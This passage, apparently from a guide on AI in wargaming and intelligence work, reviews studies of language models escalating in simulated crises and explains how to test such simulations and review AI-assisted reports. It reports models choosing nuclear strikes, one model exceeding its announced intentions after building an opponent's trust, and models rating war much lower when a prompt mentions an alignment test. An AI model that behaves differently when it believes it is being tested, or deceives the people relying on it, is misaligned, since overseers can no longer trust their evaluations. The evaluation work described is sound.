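Some games let players write any plan. Others offer a menu of permitted actions, which makes runs much easier to compare but can also skew the results. If the menu lists ten kinds of attack and two ways to talk, a player choosing at random would attack five times out of six. If it omits an option, such as letting a ship go and protesting to its owner, players can't choose that option on any turn.

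On each turn, every player reads the situation, usually writes some private reasoning, and picks an action. A misread number or an unlucky random draw can lead a model to make a move it would rarely make otherwise. The other players can't see that the move was a fluke, so they treat it as deliberate policy.

A referee works out the consequences of each move and updates the game world. If the patrol boat fires a warning shot and the referee writes that it "fired on the *Corvina*", Tarsk responds to an attack that never happened. That response becomes part of the game, and correcting the referee's sentence three turns later won't remove it. A referee program with fixed rules won't misreport a move in this way, but if a rule is wrong, the program will repeat the error every time it applies that rule.

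Finally, a person or a model writes an account of the result. That account can misstate why a player moved, leave out the runs that went differently, or reduce "Tarsk retaliated in 12 of 20 runs" to "Tarsk would retaliate". These errors can mislead the commander and whoever writes the next scenario.

### Random variation, steady bias and growing error

Random variation is the difference between runs that start out identical. A steady bias pushes every run in the same direction by about the same amount on each turn. Errors compound in the strict sense only when an error on one turn of a run makes an error on the next turn more likely.

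A small, steady bias can still have a large effect over a long run because it applies on every turn. Suppose the crisis has the same 3% chance of escalating to war on each turn. Over 20 turns, the chance of war is 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%. If a badly designed menu raises the chance to 5% on every turn, the total becomes 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The table adds a run in which the danger grows.

| Chance of war per turn | War within 5 turns | War within 20 turns | War in the last 5 turns, if none before |
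|---|---|---|---|
| 3% throughout | 14% | 46% | 14% |
| 5% throughout | 23% | 64% | 23% |
| 3%, rising by 0.2 points each turn | 16% | 63% | 28% |

The steady bias and the growing error produce almost the same total, so the total alone can't distinguish them, but their rates early and late in the run differ. Random variation can make even the total misleading. If the true chance of war is 46%, six or more of ten runs will end in war about 27% of the time.

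### Escalation over 14 simulated days

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential experiment that found random variation, steady bias and some signs of growth. Eight AI "nations", all played by the same model in any one run, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 acted as referee, and every nation received its summary of the day's consequences the next morning.

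The researchers tested five models, all long superseded, in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. They scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. All the models escalated at the start, even in a neutral scenario with no initial attack, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Scores rose from start to end for every model in every scenario, but most of these increases could have been due to chance.

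In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, escalation scores jumped by more than 50% in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that would have predicted the jumps. Nuclear attacks were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, which produced "We have it! Let's use it" as its justification for one strike.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open model, at several temperatures. At the usual temperature, average scores in ten runs ranged from about 1 to 12. With almost no randomness, they ranged from about 1 to 5, so much of the spread was random variation. The runs still escalated, which suggests a steady bias as well.

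Lowering the temperature also cut the average score by 48%, which makes it one possible way to reduce escalation. The average probably fell because violent actions are unlikely choices that random sampling sometimes picks, and they weigh heavily in the score. Averaging many runs therefore doesn't always cancel out random variation.

#### Harm that rises during a run

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of growth. Drinkall adapted Rivera and colleagues' software to simulate an air war between six nations. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 runs of 14 turns. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target, such as a hospital or a railway station, an expected number of civilian casualties based on past attacks.

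The average per strike on such a target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 20.5 in the middle turns and 27.7 in the last five. It was higher at the end than at the start for all three models. The casualty values are rough because each comes from only three historical cases. But the same values apply throughout a run, so they can't explain the rise.

The level of violence is harder to interpret because half of the 30 actions on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. But the menu didn't change during a run, so by itself it would produce a steady bias rather than a rising one.

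The rise could be error compounding, with models treating earlier strikes as a reason for worse ones. It could also be a reasonable portrayal of how wars develop, or a tendency to act more harshly late in a game regardless of what happened before. Sinha and colleagues separated similar explanations in their running-total experiment by rewriting the history the model saw. An equivalent test would give a model a peaceful history on turn 12 and check whether it still chose the hospital.

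### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February, describes the most detailed recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

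The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, a feared first strike and a threat to overthrow the government. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point won. Either side could also win early by gaining a large enough lead.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. They moved simultaneously. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number for scoring, but the models saw only the descriptions.

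The table shows how often each model reached four thresholds on the ladder. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical nuclear use (450+) | Strategic nuclear threat (850+) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

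At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of games and the threshold for strategic threats in 76%. The 95% figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because two of the actions above 450 are threats against cities rather than strikes.

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of the first-strike scenario. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme step, a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in the other, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to full strategic war.

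No model chose any of the eight concessions on the escalation ladder. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 7% of choices. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. Its median peak on the ladder also rose with a deadline, from 175 (moving tactical weapons forward) to 900. Payne suggests that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban, and that certain defeat could push it over that threshold. This is plausible, but the deadline games also had more alarming scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects.

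#### How much the rules explain

The rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decided who won. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and wonders whether training makes surrender hard to learn. The scoring offers a simpler explanation, since the models had access to the territorial balance, which moved against whichever side held back.

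Payne introduced another rule to preserve the distinction between threatening and striking, but it also gave players a reason to cross the nuclear threshold. Under this rule, a threat against cities had its full effect on territory only if someone had already used a tactical nuclear weapon.

The wording of some scenarios came close to an instruction to attack. The first-strike scenario included the words "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". The regime-survival scenario mentioned the nuclear taboo, the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons, and followed this with "all options must be considered".

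The role descriptions probably also shaped the models' apparent personalities. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", partly because it described its own unpredictability as a tool. But the briefing for one of the two leaders already described him as "unpredictable" and gave his decision style as "Intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated in its reasoning.

The accident rule shows how a random error can become a premise for later decisions. Each time a player took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, and only the affected player knew about them. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and decided to exploit that impression. Payne doesn't measure how much of the later escalation followed from accidents, so the example only illustrates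 how an error can grow.

Payne anticipates the objection that the set-up primed the models. All three models played both sides, and their distinctive habits persisted. The same rules also produced very different games. In one, GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

This is a good argument that the rules didn't force nuclear war and that the models differ. It doesn't show how often the models would use nuclear weapons under other rules, because every game used the same scoring. A bias that affects all three models equally largely cancels out in a comparison of Claude with GPT-5.2, but it remains in the 95% figure. The comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the overall rates. Even the comparisons are uncertain, because 18 games between rivals, spread over three pairings and seven scenarios, allow few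 repeats that would reveal random variation.

### The same crisis, asked again or asked differently

A researcher can isolate random variation by asking one model the same question many times. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) did this with five models, now superseded, in a simulated confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan. Each model advised the American president in its own words instead of choosing from a list of options. The researchers collected 20 answers at a time and compared every pair.

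The researchers used an automatic measure of similarity to give each pair of answers an inconsistency score, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a separate test, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning produced 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance. All five models scored well above what rewording alone would produce. In one GPT-4 pair that scored 0.73, one answer advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops, while the other advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use non-lethal force.

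Shrivastava and colleagues then removed the randomness and reworded the prompt instead. Twenty versions with the same meaning still led to different advice. Rewording caused about as much inconsistency as a low temperature of 0.2 and clearly less than the default temperature, although the paper's abstract suggests that rewording can matter more than randomness for most models. Only larger changes, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, had a much bigger effect.

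Even the smaller effect is a problem for anyone who sets the temperature to zero and runs one prompt 20 times. The 20 answers may be almost identical and look like a firm conclusion, even though swapping one word in the prompt for a synonym could have produced a different conclusion. The result is still subject to chance, because it depends on which words the designer happened to choose.

#### A launch decision in four languages

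Newer models can also answer the same strategic question differently from older ones. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so the model made only one decision, and ran each combination of model, language and prewritten history 30 times.

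The table shows how often five of the models launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

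The Claude models and, in one case, Gemini Pro launched much less often in Japanese. GPT-5.2 and the four models not shown launched in most runs whatever the language. Other languages did not reliably reduce launches. Gemini Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese when it was already winning, and Claude Opus's launch rate rose from 0% in English to 30% in Portuguese when the sides were level.

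Touchent then tested whether the difference came from the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning. When the prompt was already in English, telling Claude Sonnet to write its analysis in English raised the winning side's launch rate from 40% to 93%. When the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Translation can't explain that gap, because only the instruction changed. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often brought up civilian deaths and moral duty, which were not in the prompt.

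The launch rates are weak evidence of what a real adviser would do. In the prompt, the model's leadership expected it to "WIN", and launching guaranteed victory with no penalty within the game. The differences between languages are more informative because all the language versions shared these features.

A language effect is a steady bias for a given prompt, so repeating the English version a thousand times wouldn't reveal it. The study also shows random variation, since Claude Sonnet launched in some runs and held back in others under the same conditions. It can't show whether errors grow from turn to turn, because each run contained a single decision. In English, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs when it was ahead and 93% when the sides were level, so a referee that wrongly told the leading side it had lost its advantage might more than double the chance of a launch on the next turn.

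### What a summary of the runs can hide

Suppose the commander reads that "in 60% of simulations, stopping the *Corvina* led to fighting". If that means 12 runs out of 20, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, given random variation alone. The commander also can't check for a steady bias without knowing the menu, the roles and the language of the prompt, or for error that grew during the runs without knowing whether fighting began on the second day or the nineteenth.

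An average score can even give the opposite impression from the individual runs. In Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario, Llama 2 Chat had an average escalation score of 4.4, compared with 9.8 for GPT-4. Yet Llama averaged six violent actions and 0.4 nuclear ones per run, while GPT-4 took none. GPT-4 apparently scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, including a lot of minor posturing that added to its total.

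Accounts of a simulation can also contain ordinary errors. Rivera and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's rise from 10.15 to 26.02 as an increase of 256%, but the later score is 256% of the earlier one, so the increase is 156%. Payne explains in the main text that the accident rule, which uses a random number, caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars, but in several footnotes he describes GPT-5.2 as having chosen them. Someone who quoted only a footnote would wrongly blame the model for those wars.

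A better account of the *Corvina* runs would give the number of runs, the spread of outcomes, the rate of escalation early and late, and the exact prompt and menu. It would also separate what the players chose from what the referee or chance imposed. This would take perhaps half a page, and without it a reader can't tell which of the three problems might be present.

### Strategic reasoning or artefact

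Payne argues that these games reveal real strategic reasoning. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84% of the time. At higher levels it went further than it had announced 60% to 70% of the time, and opponents who had learned to trust it failed to adapt. Nobody had told the models to build trust and then exploit it. Claude's forecasts of an opponent's move were within 50 points on the ladder about two thirds of the time. Payne thinks such simulations could help researchers explore crises that are too rare or dangerous to study otherwise, if they first calibrate the simulations against human reasoning.

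*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses games between models to test theories of international relations, including theories about how messages between rivals create informal rules. It does not claim that the models behave like leaders or states.

The opposing view is that these results are mostly artefacts of prompts, scoring and training data. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may escalate because the scholarly literature they were trained on covers how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate, though they did not test this. Touchent's results are stronger evidence for this view, because if an instruction to write in English more than doubles the launch rate, something other than the strategic situation is driving the decision.

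The models' written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence, because it may not be what produced the move. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often accurately described how its opponent was exploiting its restraint, then kept playing the same way.

Both views can be right about different uses of the same run. A claim such as "there is a 60% chance of war" depends on every detail of the set-up, so the evidence for artefacts counts heavily against it. But a run can also give the staff an idea they might not have thought of themselves, such as "Tarsk might take a warning shot as the start of a blockade". They can judge that idea by what they know of Tarsk, even if the game was badly designed.

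## Testing a simulation before its results inform a decision

How much testing a simulation needs depends on how people will use it. The commander's staff could use their game about stopping the *Corvina* in several ways.

| Use | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | What might Tarsk do that we haven't thought of? | Someone who knows Tarsk finds the idea plausible |
| Comparing options | Is boarding the ship riskier than following it? | The difference survives changes to the set-up, and similar comparisons have matched how people behave |
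| Estimating a probability | How likely is fighting if we board? | Earlier estimates made this way matched how often things happened |

As in Payne's games, a bias that raises the estimated risk of both options equally has little effect on a comparison between them, but it still makes each probability too high.

In *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (Defense One, 2025), Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND, a policy research organisation, offer another way to judge the risk, based on how well people already understand the topic and the type of game. AI is fairly safe for running many variations of a familiar game on a familiar topic, because people can cross-check the results. The most dangerous case is a new type of game on a poorly understood topic. They also warn that games with AI players can mislead anyone who wants to know why people make the choices they do.

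### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US military's current formal rules for accepting simulations are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024).

Verification checks whether a simulation matches its designer's description and specifications. If the design gives Tarsk only its own intelligence, for example, Tarsk's player must not see the other side's plans.

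Validation determines how accurately the simulation represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for that use. Both apply only to that use, so the *Corvina* game might be good enough for training new staff but not for estimating the risk of war.

The rules require more testing when the decision is more important or riskier. Under them, the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a simulation represents foreign forces and capabilities accurately. The rules don't mention language models, but their definition of a simulation seems broad enough to include a game that uses them. It is less clear whether "capabilities" covers how a foreign president makes decisions, which is what an AI player simulates.

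### Checking that the game follows its rules

A convincing story is poor evidence that a game ran correctly. When AI played the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's game without people, it produced a coherent narrative but with "critical procedural failures". Supplying the rules in a structured format significantly improved compliance with them in a later phase. A program can do much of the checking for such failures, for instance by confirming that every move was legal and that no sunken ship moved again.

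Verification is harder when the referee is a language model, because there may be no rule to check its decisions against. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how consistent such a referee is by running the same AI again on 378 player actions from nine games, with the die rolls held fixed. The rerun changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when a rulebook set the difficulty of each action and the AI could only adjust it, compared with 14% to 16% when the AI set the difficulty itself.

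These rates matter more when a conclusion depends on several rulings. One published finding from the exercise depended on 15. If rulings change independently, all 15 would stay the same in a second run 46% of the time at a 5% rate of change, but only 9% of the time at a 15% rate.

The total number of successes can hide changes in individual outcomes. A panel of four AI referees changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, so 24 outcomes must have changed in one direction and 16 in the other. Epstein measured consistency rather than correctness. The players in these games also followed a script, so a changed outcome could not alter later moves, as it could in a live game.

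### Repeating the run

Suppose the staff run the game ten times and no run ends in fighting. If the game's true rate of fighting were 26%, ten peaceful runs would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out only rates above 26%. Twenty peaceful runs would lower that limit to 14%. For longer series, the 3/n rule for checked claims is a good approximation, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 peaceful runs.

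Comparing options also takes more runs than people might expect. Suppose boarding leads to fighting in 12 of 20 runs and following the ship does so in 7 of 20. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the options were equally risky. The staff would need about 60 runs of each option to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 35%.

Frontier models' answers vary enough between runs to make this testing necessary. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each nuclear policy question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options every time. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts.

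#### Why more runs don't remove a shared bias

Repeated runs measure how often something happens in the game. Suppose the real chance of fighting is 30%, but leaving the option to protest to the ship's owner off the menu raises the rate in the game to 60%. With 2,000 runs, the staff would get a result within about two percentage points of 60%. The extra runs would not correct the error, and the staff would probably be more confident in the result than they were after 20 runs.

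### Changing the wording and the model

A second model can expose a bias in the first only if it doesn't have the same bias. In Jensen and colleagues' test of eight models, the share of answers in which the model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three of the eight. Staff who tested only one model with one wording would have missed both differences.

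Agreement between models is harder to interpret. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This pattern may reflect a real difference in how North Korea would behave, or the models may have learned the same stereotype. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right because it has no correct answers.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, agree with Rivera and colleagues that models' training data may contain much more about escalation than de-escalation, and add a second possible source of shared bias. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This is plausible, though Panda and Reddie acknowledge that nobody knows with much certainty how models weigh such material.

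#### When the prompt mentions a test

Telling a model that it is being tested can change the test's results. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a leader deciding whether to start a war and to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. Half the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

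That sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. This shift happened mainly because success and public support counted for less, not because the models consistently gave civilian casualties more weight.

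Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceptive. The sentence is unusually blunt, so a subtler sign of a test might have a smaller effect. But a model that looks restrained in a safety test could be more warlike in an exercise that doesn't mention testing. The staff should test the exact prompt they intend to use, both with and without any words that suggest an evaluation. "This is a simulation" might be one such phrase, although the experiment did not include it.

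### Changing one assumption at a time

If the staff add a diplomatic option to the menu and make Tarsk's president less reckless at the same time, they won't know which change reduced the fighting. Changing one assumption at a time solves that problem, but it misses combinations, such as an option that only a cautious president would use. When there are few assumptions, running every combination is better. Chupilkin did this with five factors, each either high or low, which gave 32 scenarios.

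Elbaum and Panter changed small parts of Rivera and colleagues' game to see whether they could reduce escalation. They lowered the temperature and tried three short additions to the prompt. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the average escalation score by 8%. Asking each nation to think privately about balancing its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28%. Asking each nation to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57%, and none of those ten runs included a nuclear action.

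Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can control escalation with simple methods. That is a reasonable argument about a model that advises a government, if the effect also holds for models other than the small one they tested. But reduced escalation doesn't show that the simulation became more realistic. If the real Tarsk would escalate, a prompt that steers the simulated Tarsk toward peace makes the game less accurate. They accept that escalation is not always undesirable, and their scores don't measure whether the nations achieved their aims.

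In the National Security Institute's Arctic game, the instructions for the AI playing Russia included a penalty for escalation, and the AI never made a direct nuclear threat. The institute's report names the penalty as one likely reason for this caution. Running the game again without the penalty would show how much of the caution came from that design choice.

### Comparing AI players with people

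*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study that compares AI models with experts. In it, 214 people with national security or academic backgrounds, in 48 teams, responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models, all long superseded, played the same game by simulating whole teams.

The researchers compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the human teams on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Counting these as matches is generous, because a real difference may not reach statistical significance with only 48 human teams.

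The simulated discussions were much less humanlike. Players rarely disagreed, even when told to, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. A planner who used these models to compare a cautious leadership with a reckless one would probably have found no difference, even if the real leaderships would have acted differently.

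#### Matching choices and matching reactions

Similar totals don't guarantee similar behaviour. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple game in which two players each choose 0 or 1 at random. In the next round, the first player repeats their choice, and the second sees it before choosing again. A human second player copies the first, while a model does the opposite, so the humans always end up coordinated and the models never do. A count of actions would still show a perfect match between humans and models, because each player chooses 1 half the time.

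When a simulation is used to compare options, it is therefore more useful to test whether the models react to a change as people do. Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of a new weapon, the training of its crew and China's response. Only China's response significantly affected the human teams. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but GPT-3.5, which matched the most individual actions, also reacted to the crew's training.

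#### Agreement over successive rounds

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with students in four crisis simulations, three of which had two rounds. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude agreeing most. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Participants chose from three to six options, so random choices would match the students' roughly 17% to 33% of the time.

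The comparison was uneven, which weakens this as evidence that models and people make increasingly different choices as a crisis develops. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before making their next choices. Under the published prompt, the models had to decide both rounds at once, so they apparently had no results to react to. The simulations also seem to have had only one group of students for each country or organisation, so there is no way to tell how often two groups of people would agree.

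#### Asking experts whether it looks right

The National Security Institute tested the AI using expert opinion instead of a human team playing Russia. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and military representatives played against the AI, and they and outside specialists on Russia then assessed its behaviour. Both groups recognised its mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations as typical of Russia. But the specialists found the AI too logical and measured, without the sudden, disproportionate moves they would expect from the Kremlin.

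Experts' comments on a simulation can identify missing behaviour with little effort. They are weaker evidence that the rest of the simulation is accurate, because experts may approve a move that fits their expectations even if the real government would do something else. A fairer test would mix AI moves with moves by human specialists and not tell the experts which were which.

Human players are an imperfect standard too. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* describes a Taiwan game in which people escalated and the AI played defensively, whereas Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than people. The difference could come from the models, the scenario or the people. An American expert playing a Chinese leader may also make different choices than a real Chinese leader would.

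Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data only about models. In their view, the main product of a war game is the players' reasoning, which the players can explain and be questioned about afterwards. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's responses and analyse notes from the debriefing. This is a strong objection to using an all-AI game to explain how leaders think, but it matters less if the staff only want ideas.

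### Replaying past crises

Unlike experts or students, a past crisis provides a record of what governments did. The staff could give each AI player only the information its government had at the time, then check whether any of the runs matches what happened.

The main danger in replaying a historical crisis is that the model's training data already includes the outcome. The data contains many accounts of how the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully, so the model might be recalling a peaceful result rather than predicting it. Changing the names and dates helps, but a distinctive sequence of events may still identify the crisis. Jensen and colleagues drew their scenarios partly from research on real crises and generalised them until none described a particular case. That makes recall less likely, but it also removes the historical outcome that a replay needs for comparison, and perhaps details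 that influenced the leaders.

The staff can ask the model in a separate conversation to identify the disguised crisis, although a wrong guess doesn't rule out memory. They can also change a decisive fact, such as a secret concession that made a settlement possible. If the game still follows history exactly, the model may be repeating what it has read. The safest choice is a crisis that began after the model's training data ended, with web search switched off.

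Replaying one past crisis can't validate a probability. If a simulation gives a 30% chance of war and no war followed, that outcome is consistent with a true chance of 5%, 30% or 60%. The staff would need to replay many crises, including some that ended in war. No crisis between nuclear-armed states has ended in nuclear war, so replay can't show whether a simulation produces nuclear strikes at a realistic rate.

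### What forecasting contests add

AI systems have become very good at predicting real events. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a separate comparison, on questions from May to August, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were statistically tied. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025.

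These results are strong evidence because each question has a deadline and a known answer. The Brier score is a simple way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If such events happen 70% of the time, the average is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Over many questions, a forecaster who is regularly too confident will get a worse score.

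An unscored scenario never gets this test. If the commander decides not to board the *Corvina*, nobody will learn whether Tarsk would have fought. If the patrol boat does board, the single outcome will be too little evidence to judge an estimate of 60%.

Success at forecasting doesn't show that a model can simulate events well. Zheng and colleagues tested models on 30 tasks based on classic social experiments, such as whether a change in the rules makes a group cooperate more. The best score was 0.847 when models directly predicted the direction of each effect, but 0.453 when they had to play the participants and produce the effect through their actions. Results tended to be worse with more causal steps between the change and the outcome, as would happen if errors compound.

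So if the staff want a probability, they should get it from a forecasting system with a good record, and use the simulation to explore how events might unfold. They can also build a record of forecasts about Tarsk, using questions that will soon have answers, such as whether its navy will escort a merchant ship before the end of June. Good scores on these questions would be only indirect evidence of accuracy in forecasting an armed clash.

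### Accepting a simulation for one use

The Department of Defense's rules require a record of the version tested, its intended use, its limitations and who accepted it. For a game with AI players, that record should include the exact model, prompt, menu and temperature, since a change to any of these can alter the result. Companies can also update a model without notice, so the staff should keep a fixed set of test runs and repeat them before each use, especially if their department replaces its models every few months.

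The officer who accepts the *Corvina* game might approve it for generating ideas once the game follows its rules and a specialist on Tarsk has reviewed the moves. To approve it for comparing boarding with following, the officer would need about 60 runs of each option, repeated with other wordings and models, and some evidence that people react to the same change in the same way as the models. The officer should refuse to approve "a 60% chance of fighting" for the commander's briefing, however many runs produced it.

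## Reviewing and releasing a report that AI helped write

The last chance to stop an error is when someone decides whether to release a finished report to the people who will act on it. By then the *Corvina* report may combine an AI summary, a count of similar shipments and an idea from a simulation, and the person approving it may have produced none of them.

### From draft to release

The report first needs a label that tells readers what AI did. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 505, already requires American intelligence agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can omit the notice if it would endanger operations, security, or sources and methods.

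A bare notice may not achieve much. If AI helps with most reports, most will carry the same watermark, and readers will probably stop noticing it. In Xie and colleagues' tests of AI agents, warnings that nobody had to act on made almost no difference. A more useful label identifies the parts that AI wrote and the important claims that lack support:

> A language model summarised sources A, B and C and drafted paragraphs 2 to 4. No source describes the contents of the crates. J. Marsh checked every claim in paragraph 2 against the sources on 6 May.

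*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study that British intelligence bodies commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, found that the officials and analysts consulted generally thought a final report need only state that AI played a part. Detail about a tool could overload decision-makers or lead them to give its output too much weight. That is a fair argument against describing the tool, but the report can still state that nobody saw inside the crates, which a commander can understand without technical knowledge.

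McMahon points out that the analyst may also not know that AI helped produce the material they received. In that case, the label should read "not known", the same way a gap in a trace would be marked.

One named person should then answer for the report. Directive 505 keeps staff responsible for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI, and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings. McMahon's proposed addition to Directive 203 is more specific, requiring analysts to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. A supervisor could test this by asking the named person to defend the conclusion aloud without using the chatbot. That person also needs enough time to review the report and the authority to stop its release, or they could be blamed for errors they had no means to prevent.

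The depth of the review should depend on the harm an error could do.

| Worst likely result of an error | Example | Review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted time | A daily digest of port news | Software checks the citations, and a person samples some digests each week |
| Misdirected work | A request for more images of Port Ansel | The author checks every claim the request depends on and a random sample of the rest |
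| Force, arrest or another step that is hard to reverse | Boarding the *Corvina* | A second person checks every claim against the raw sources |

A report can move down this table after release. A note written as background for a request for images might become the reason for a boarding a week later. So a new use should trigger a new review, even if the text hasn't changed.

When the potential harm is high, the second person should be someone who did not work on the draft, and they should read the sources before opening it. If they start with the dock worker's notes, they will write down "crates labelled pump parts, contents unseen" and notice at once that the draft is different. A reviewer who has read the draft first will already be thinking of missiles, and may take the vague label as a sign of concealment.

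A reviewer who isn't cleared to see the raw source can still ask the agency that collected it a narrow question, such as "Does any source describe what was inside the crates?" This works better than "Can you confirm this report?", which invites a quick yes.

The reviewer can then release, hold or reject the report. Releasing it is reasonable if the sources support each claim that the conclusion depends on, or if the text clearly presents that claim as a judgement. If someone could still check a claim in time, the reviewer can hold the report, but should set a deadline and make someone responsible for getting the missing evidence. If the evidence doesn't arrive by then, the report should go out without the claim.

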